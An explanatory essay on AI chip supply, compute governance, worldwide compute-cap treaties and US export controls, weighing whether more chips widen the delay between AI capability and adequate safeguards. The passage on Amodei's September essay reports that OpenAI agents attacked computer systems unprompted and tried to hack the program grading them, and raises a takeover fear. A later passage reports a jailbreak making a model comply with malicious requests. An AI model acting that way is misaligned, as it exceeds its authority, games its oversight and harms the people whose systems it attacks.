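# Why unregulated AI chip supply may widen the gap between AI capability and AI safety

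## AI chips, computing power and what the gap means

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Companies that build the most capable models use hundreds of thousands of them, in data centres that together use as much electricity as a large city. Only a few firms make these chips, which are much harder to copy than a program or a published method. Some governments therefore see laws on chip sales as a way to influence who develops AI, how fast and under what conditions. This approach is called compute governance. "Compute" means the computing power used to develop or run AI, whether the user owns or rents the machines.

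Some people argue that if anyone can buy or rent as many chips as they can pay for, AI systems will grow more capable faster than people learn to make them safe. Opponents reply that safety researchers need chips too, and that no government can keep chips from a determined buyer for long. Readers need to know what the chips do, who makes and uses them, and what it would mean for safety to fall behind in order to judge between these views.

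### What the chips do

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, is a very large collection of numbers. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these numbers and adds up the results, billions of times over. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once, with fast memory beside them to supply the data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on a screen. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is descended from those GPUs.

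Developers use the chips for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers train small or partial models to find out which methods work. In a final training run, they feed an enormous body of data through one model and adjust its numbers over weeks or months to produce the version they plan to release. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular model runs in a great many copies.

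Final training runs use a minority of the compute, though they get most of the public attention. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In 2024, at least, most of the research and development compute went to experiments. The same chips can be used for inference, experiments and final training runs, so a developer can shift capacity among them. Safety work draws on the same pool.

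### Counting compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point. People count the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, for numbers in a compact 8-bit format. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure for a large one. On a single H100 it would last

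10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,600 years.

On 100,000 of them, the run would take just under six days at full rated speed. Chips do not sustain that speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. At 40% of the rated speed, the run would take about fifteen days.

Since companies use many kinds of chip, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An Amazon Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude because it compares rated specifications, and two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ in how fast they train a model.

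### From design to rented machine

A chip passes through several industries before anyone trains a model on it, and in some of them buyers have hardly any choice of supplier.

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. By the end of 2025 it had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the roughly 20 million from all makers. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei designed most of the rest. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90% in 2024, but that figure covers only GPUs for data centres, so it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

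Factories make chips by printing circuits with light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of commercial EUV machines, according to Lahiri (2026) in *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind*. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival will not appear quickly. ASML cannot simply make more machines, either. In October, it warned that it could not keep up with AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026).

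The Taiwanese company TSMC owns most of the factories that make AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips, is lower, but it reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging.

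Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Wafers were less of a problem because these companies could still outbid phone and laptop makers for them. Almost no other buyers were left to outbid for high-bandwidth memory, so getting more of it required more factories.

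The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of them rent it out over the internet, which is known as cloud computing. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Customers can also rent computing power from abroad, and a law that covers only where chips are shipped will miss them.

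### Why chips might be a point of control

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and skilled people each low on at least one.

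Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits, a grid connection and a lot of land. Satellites can find most such buildings, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing or whether they contain AI chips, since most large data centres hold ordinary servers. A determined state could also build underground, at extra cost.

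Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can. But anyone can copy a method once it is public, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s. Control over chips also doesn't extend to trained models. A trained model is a file, and a thief who obtains it needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to create it.

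The third and simplest property is quantifiability. An inspector can count chips, look up their speed, and estimate how large a training run they could support. No one can measure a research team's talent this way. The estimate for chips is only an upper limit, though, and doesn't show whether the owner is training a dangerous model or using the chips to recommend videos.

The concentrated supply chain is useful to regulators because a rule binding ASML, TSMC or Nvidia reaches nearly every buyer in the world. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this could change. Some analysts think other tools could replace EUV machines, though much less efficiently.

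All this concerns whether control is feasible. The nineteen disagree about whether it is wise, and they warn that careless controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

### Who uses the compute

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported capacity in terms of electrical power, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a roughly seventeenfold rise in two years. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips perform more computation per watt. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

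The conversion assumes that OpenAI's chips in each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. For the end of 2025, the power method gives 1.74 million and the spending method gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives about 506,000, compared with 384,000 from the power method in the same comparison. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about four and a half times in 2025 by the power method, or a little over three times by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it rests on a direct disclosure.

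For the other developers the evidence is thinner, as the ranges for the end of 2025 show:

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

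These ranges are too wide to show whether OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind. The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The figures for Google and Meta are uncertain because neither company publishes how much of its huge chip fleet goes to its AI laboratory and how much goes to advertising, video recommendations or outside customers. Epoch AI calls its own estimate of Meta's split "pretty rough".

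Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably had under half. These shares are uncertain partly because the total in operation is uncertain. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five middle estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for biology or robotics probably use much of the rest.

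The leading developers' share of compute is probably rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If the top two developers began with 20% of the total and kept outgrowing it at that rate, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Until then, they can grow faster than the chip industry by taking chips that would have gone to others, but after that they can grow only as fast as chip production.

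### The gap, and why it is a delay

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Testers can measure its capability in many ways, including exam scores and its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Safety has no comparable overall measure. Safety work includes making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for danger and preventing their misuse, and each of these has its own measures or none. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, researchers can't subtract that figure from a ten-hour time horizon to measure the gap between capability and safety. The same 99% may be enough for a model that can write insults but far too low for one that can help design a virus, because a user can keep asking and about one request in a hundred will get through.

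Advances in capability and safety can both be dated, so the gap between them is best understood as the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of adequate safeguards. If models learn to break into banks' computers in January, and defences good enough to stop them are in place in October, the gap for that capability is nine months. The gap is negative if the defences come first, and has no end if they never come. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, so two people can agree on every event and still disagree about the length of the gap.

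A simplified calculation shows how chip supply could affect the gap between AI capability and AI safety. Suppose safety researchers deal with dangerous capabilities one at a time and need nine months for each. If a new capability appears every twelve months, each safeguard arrives nine months late. If more chips bring a new capability every six months, the first safeguard is nine months late, the second twelve and the third fifteen, and the backlog keeps growing. But if the extra chips also halve the time safety work takes, each safeguard is only four and a half months late, a smaller gap than at the start. Real safety work doesn't proceed strictly one capability at a time, and one safeguard may cover several capabilities. Still, faster AI progress widens the gap only if safety work fails to keep up, and chips may affect the pace of both.

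### What "unregulated" means

Unregulated supply means that no law limits who may buy or rent AI chips, how many they may have, or what they may use them for. Chips can still be scarce. Because memory makers are sold out, prices and waiting lists ration chips regardless of the law.

AI chip supply in 2026 is partly regulated, chiefly through American export controls. For example, a January rule caps exports of Nvidia's H200 to China at half of cumulative US sales, according to Epoch AI. Such rules restrict some buyers abroad but leave American developers free to order as many chips as they can pay for.

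## The case for limiting everyone's computing power

Supporters of a worldwide limit on computing power believe that more chips speed up capability far more than safety. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More chips make AI capability grow faster.
2. Safety work depends less on chips and more on people, experience and calendar time.
3. Competition makes developers spend new chips mainly on capability.
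4. Therefore, a faster supply of chips lengthens the delay before safeguards are adequate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the book, he thought faster hardware progress was probably bad, partly because machine intelligence would arrive sooner and developers could build it with less understanding, using brute force. Bostrom assumed that the world is fairly safe while it waits for AI. People have less reason to want a delay if they expect a catastrophe from another source, such as biotechnology, or hope that advanced technology will save the lives of people alive today.

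### Why safety work might not keep up

Few people deny that more chips speed up capability, though they disagree about how much. The claim that safety work needs calendar time is more contentious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, illustrates it with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. In the model, alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year projects that run in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them, because every step depends on the one before.

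If dangerous AI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time. But they fail if their work makes it arrive two years sooner, even if that work also completes all 900 years of the other research.

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on some problems being impossible to speed up. Soares thinks theoretical problems are like this, since a field may need a new generation of researchers to find the right concepts. A large team can more easily divide up the work of observing how current models behave. Some commenters on the note objected that engineering usually goes faster with more people, as it has in wartime, and that safety researchers have to learn from experiments. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet because nobody knows what a solution would involve.

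Some safety work simply takes time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems will be able to attack critical computer networks before those networks are all secure. They also suggest that governments should wait to allow more powerful AI until alignment researchers have built up a record of success over several years, a wait that more chips can't shorten.

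Calendar time may hold back capability as well. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where engineers have to identify, install and test an improvement, probably several times, before the factory becomes more productive. Hiring more engineers doesn't remove those steps. If AI research has many steps like these, extra chips will speed up capability less than supporters of a limit fear.

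Competition is meant to explain why developers wouldn't use their new chips to catch up on safety. Fortune (2026), reporting on a July letter from people inside the leading AI companies, says they want the government to step in because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. This is a good reason to expect developers to keep up their capability research, but safety researchers could still get some of the new chips. If a company gives them 5% of its compute and keeps that share the same as its total doubles, their compute doubles too. Competition therefore widens the gap only if it reduces their share, or if safety research gains less than capability research from the same doubling.

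### When slower supply narrows the gap

A little algebra shows what has to be true for the argument to work. Put capability and safety on the same scale, so that capability is the level the best models have reached and safety is the highest level for which adequate safeguards exist. If compute grows at rate g, let

capability grow at a·g + k, and

safety grow at b·g + s.

Here a and b are how much capability and safety gain from growth in compute. The other two terms, k and s, are the progress that people would make even if compute stopped growing. The gap between the two levels then grows at

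(a − b)·g + (k − s).

Slowing chip supply lowers g, which slows the gap's growth only if a is greater than b. If a and b are equal, chip supply doesn't affect the gap. If b is greater, slowing supply makes the gap grow faster. Even when a is greater, the gap can keep growing without new chips if k is greater than s.

The table gives two examples with invented numbers. Compute growth is in doublings per year, and the other columns are in levels per year.

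| Invented example | Compute (g) | Capability | Safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gains more from chips: a = 3, b = 1, k = 1, s = 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| The same, with slower supply | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Safety gains more from chips: a = 1, b = 3, k = 5, s = 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The same, with slower supply | 1 | 6 | 4 | +2 |

When capability gains more from chips than safety does, halving the growth of compute stops the gap between them from growing. Suppose both start at level zero. With the faster supply, models reach level 7 after a year, and safeguards for that level arrive about five months later. With the slower supply, safeguards keep pace. When safety gains more from chips, slower supply instead creates a gap where there was none. Models reach level 6 after a year, and safeguards for that level arrive six months later.

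A smaller gap in levels doesn't always mean a shorter delay. If a is 3, b is 1, and k and s are both 2, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the gap, from four levels a year to two. But safeguards for level 8 are 12 months late with the faster supply and almost 13 months late with the slower one, because the shortage of chips slows safety work too. Slower supply shortens the delay only if a exceeds b by enough to make up for the slower safety work.

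Real progress doesn't follow straight lines, and nobody can measure b directly as long as safety has no overall measure. Still, a supporter of limits needs some reason to think a is well above b.

### A faster frontier and more developers

Extra chips can help the leading developers build more capable models sooner. They can also enable new developers to build dangerous systems that only a few companies could build before. Bostrom worried about this too, because he expected plentiful hardware to give small projects a better chance and thought they would be less likely to care about safety.

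The algebra above describes only the frontier. When many developers can build a dangerous system, a safeguard has to reach all of them. If the leading company develops a safeguard in nine months but a careless developer with an equally capable model never uses it, the delay for that developer's model continues indefinitely.

Slowing the frontier would require limiting a handful of very large companies, most of them in the United States and China. Keeping dangerous systems away from careless developers could leave those companies alone, but it would require controlling many more buyers, and their number would grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which many more organisations could afford.

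### Proposals for worldwide limits

Several people have drafted treaties to control computing power. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Andrea Miotti and a colleague presented one that would ban developing AI systems above a set limit on compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposed an international agency that would agree limits on computation with member countries, which would then make those limits law. Members would use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join. More recent proposals give more detail about who would enforce the rules.

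*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the mildest proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs and check whether each country enforced them. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed the check. The agreement would not cap the world's computing power, and older chips and small quantities would mostly stay outside it.

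Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to participate actively, because the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are based there. A country that broke the rules would lose its supply of chips. Belfield expects this penalty to be serious because stockpiled chips soon become uncompetitive with newer generations. To stop smuggling, members would keep a registry of chips, which could start with reports from just six companies, and auditors would carry out random checks on it.

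Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries where developers could escape regulation much as companies use tax havens to escape tax. The agreement therefore mainly targets careless developers. It would slow frontier AI development only if regulators in member countries chose to, for instance by refusing to approve a training run. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could seem unfair to large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China might consider it hostile, although American export controls already deny China advanced chips and the agreement would give it a way to regain access to them.

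*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop any training run above an agreed size. The paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling, which an expert panel would revise as training methods improved.

Under the proposal, the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, among others, would also set production quotas for their chipmakers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for makers of controlled drugs. A company that exceeded its quota could face fines and lose its licence or its access to manufacturing equipment. Cloud companies would have to check who their large customers were, and chips might stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence.

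A production quota leaves fewer chips for everyone, including safety researchers and hospitals. It could do harm if safety work gains as much from chips as capability work does. A ceiling on the size of training runs leaves chips available, but developers might get round it by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across chips with roughly a hundredth of the connection speed previously needed, which weakens any rule that relies on keeping clusters small. Al Ramiah's team does not assume that governments are willing to create such a system or that all of the technology is ready.

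MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is the most drastic. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the large run described in the previous section. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about three times this limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could continue to use existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

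To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone training a forbidden model on unmonitored chips would therefore need either a long time or a way to link many small clusters.

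The draft would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan, but they argue that without it inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller clusters and eventually home computers. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how inspectors could check for forbidden research. Few people now have the skills to advance frontier AI, and they need compute to test their ideas, which should make them easier to monitor. If AI systems take over the research, monitoring human experts will be much less useful.

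The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto its decisions. The aim would be for every country to join. Members would sanction violators before turning to sabotage, chip seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. These measures could also apply to countries that had never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters.

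### Whether countries would keep to a limit

A worldwide limit gives each government a strong reason to cheat. If advanced AI brings wealth and military power, a country gains most by continuing in secret while its rivals stop, and has most to fear from stopping while a rival continues. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have partly failed. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while North Korea joined, withdrew and built them despite sanctions. It is also unclear who could punish the United States or China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

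Scher and colleagues agree that a partial limit would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody stopped the rest of the world, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

But they argue that cheating wouldn't benefit anyone, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and building one would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Governments that understood this would not want to cheat and would have every reason to stop anyone who tried. This argument depends on governments believing that a superintelligence can't be controlled. A government that expected to control its own would still have a reason to cheat, and only the risk of getting caught and punished could deter it.

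A large secret project would be hard to hide. It would need thousands of chips, and probably only two or three factories can run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips, according to *Article VI AI chip production monitoring*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The project's scientists might also reveal it, and the draft would have member countries offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

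Confirming a suspected violation could be harder. Under the draft, a surprise inspection requires the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would have to rely on spies and satellites, then decide whether the evidence justified attacking a nuclear power.

A country could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. Because its chips would still exist, it might be able to start a large training run before anyone could respond. Scher and colleagues considered an agreement to dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and they are optimistic that close monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough.

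No such agreement is close. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept one. The two governments have since begun planning talks on AI risk. But in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise them to limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid export controls or anything resembling an arms-control deal.

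Some people who favour an international limit would start with American companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing them down would slow China too, in part because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If so, the United States could gain more than six months by pausing on its own, though a Chinese company that didn't need American models would still catch up.

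## The case for keeping chips from rivals and using the lead for safety

Some people who worry about AI safety would rely on export controls because these, unlike a worldwide limit on computing power, don't need China's consent. Their plan is to keep advanced chips from China, let American developers build up a long lead, and have those developers use part of that lead for safety work. The best-known supporter of this plan is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, gives much of the reasoning behind the plan.

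### How a lead buys time

When two rivals are equally advanced, whichever pauses to work on safety falls behind, so neither wants to pause. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to pass safety laws. A country that is well ahead can pause for part of its lead to work on safety and still be first.

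Suppose an American model learns to break into banks' computers in January, and its developers need nine months to build adequate safeguards. If China is three months behind, a Chinese model can do the same in April. American developers who paused until October would fall six months behind, and to keep even a one-month lead, they could pause for only two months. If China is 18 months behind, its model arrives in July of the following year, so the Americans can finish all nine months of safety work and still be nine months ahead.

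But they can use those 18 months only once. A second dangerous capability that needed nine months of work would use up the rest of the lead. To keep pausing, the leader has to regain ground between pauses by advancing faster than its rival. Suppose American developers can make 12 units of progress a year and Chinese developers, short of chips, can make only eight. The Americans could slow down by a third indefinitely without losing ground. If both could make 12, any American slowdown would shorten the lead.

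A long lead doesn't by itself make the Chinese model any safer, but by the time the model arrives, its developers might have adopted the American safeguards, or defenders might have repaired the systems it could attack. For example, Anthropic says that developers of the Firefox web browser, with access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

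Supporters also want American developers to reach dangerous capabilities first because they consider American developers more careful. Anthropic cites a 2025 count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cites a US government test of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are large, but they concern publication and misuse, and don't show that American developers would be better at controlling a much more capable system.

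### Why chips might decide the lead

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China caught up. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he acknowledged that China has plenty of engineers and added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. American law can do little about either, but it can restrict exports of chips and chipmaking tools. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and factories made perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

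Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow over time because developers with more chips can run more experiments, which lead to better methods, and can use their own AI systems to do more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter U.S. controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

People outside Anthropic agree that chips matter most. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that compute was the factor likely to decide the contest. Chinese executives have also complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

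Yet the American lead is short. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at "at least several months" and thought that 12 to 24 months might be possible with tighter controls. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that was quickly catching up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The lead is therefore closer to the three-month example than to the 18-month one, even though the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022.

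Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers get round the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that same July that Anthropic was urging tighter controls and warning that distillation was rapidly closing the gap. If Anthropic is right, the lead should grow once governments close these routes. Chips would matter less than Anthropic believes if the lead still stayed at a few months.

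### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

Amodei at first defended export controls mainly as a way to keep democracies more powerful than China. He made this case in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* in January 2025. Within weeks, DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at lower cost, which raised doubts about the controls. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the controls had become more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. If China could get them, he feared it might take a "commanding lead on the global stage", as 404 Media reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips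 Is 'Existentially Important'*.

One objection in the online post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* was that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. A commenter replied that China probably still wouldn't have enough chips to run them on a competitive scale. In February, Schneider (2025) interviewed Amodei in *ChinaTalk* about whether a race with China was inevitable and whether export controls conflicted with his hope that AI would benefit humanity broadly.

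A year later Amodei's position had hardly changed. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he compared selling chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that in the same month Amodei also considered it impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped.

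In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the US government test frontier models and block unsafe ones, much as it does with aircraft, but did not yet propose slowing AI development. It also called for democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Amodei thought a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

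Amodei did so in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

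He also thought developers could now make good use of extra time. In 2023, when others called for a pause, models were too simple to show the behaviour that worried people, so studying them would have taught researchers little about it. Current models do show it, and he believed another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since a Chinese lead would itself be a grave danger. Export controls and slower progress are therefore parts of the same plan, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay asks the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling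 and remote access.

### The plan for slowing down

The September essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its competitors. Developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

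In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, explains:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before its release.
- Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine frontier models and could block a release or a training run.
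- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as examiners do in large banks.
- A speed limit would restrict how quickly companies could use new AI systems to build the next ones.
- A qualified agency would block any model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match.

For the last of these, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that thresholds, unlike a cap on compute, wouldn't directly reduce demand for chips. So under Amodei's plan, American developers could still buy as many chips as they could pay for, and only rivals would face limits on supply.

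Anthropic's CEO still opposes a complete halt to AI development unless China stops too. In December he said he would support a pause only as part of a global freeze that outsiders could verify (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

### What safety rules cost compared with chip sales

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose the Race with China* (2025) that the safety laws under discussion would shrink American developers' lead very little, while selling advanced chips to China could shrink it much more. He is responding to opponents of safety laws, who often argue that such laws would hand the lead to China.

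Chip sales to China could shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose American developers have 10 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both totals triple every year. If safety rules use up 1% of the American total, the ratio falls to 9.9, a delay of about three days. If chip sales double China's compute, the ratio falls to 5, and China gains more than seven months.

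The comparison works for rules about testing and reporting, which use money and computing power. Amodei's later proposals could shrink the lead far more, since an agency that blocked a training run for six months would use up six months of it. Someone who accepts Alexander's argument about light rules could still think that strict ones would let China catch up.

### Where the withheld chips go

Export controls may also speed up frontier AI development in the United States. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as the main constraint on how fast companies can add computing power. In November 2025 the head of TSMC said demand was about three times what his company could produce. TSMC has since run its 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, near or above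 their planned capacity, partly by putting off maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

As long as factories can't make more, a chip that China doesn't get goes to someone else. In March 2026, after uncertainty over the rules had stalled sales of its H200 to China, Nvidia moved some of its capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. The move didn't reduce the world's computing power and may have increased it, since newer chips do more calculations for the same amount of silicon.

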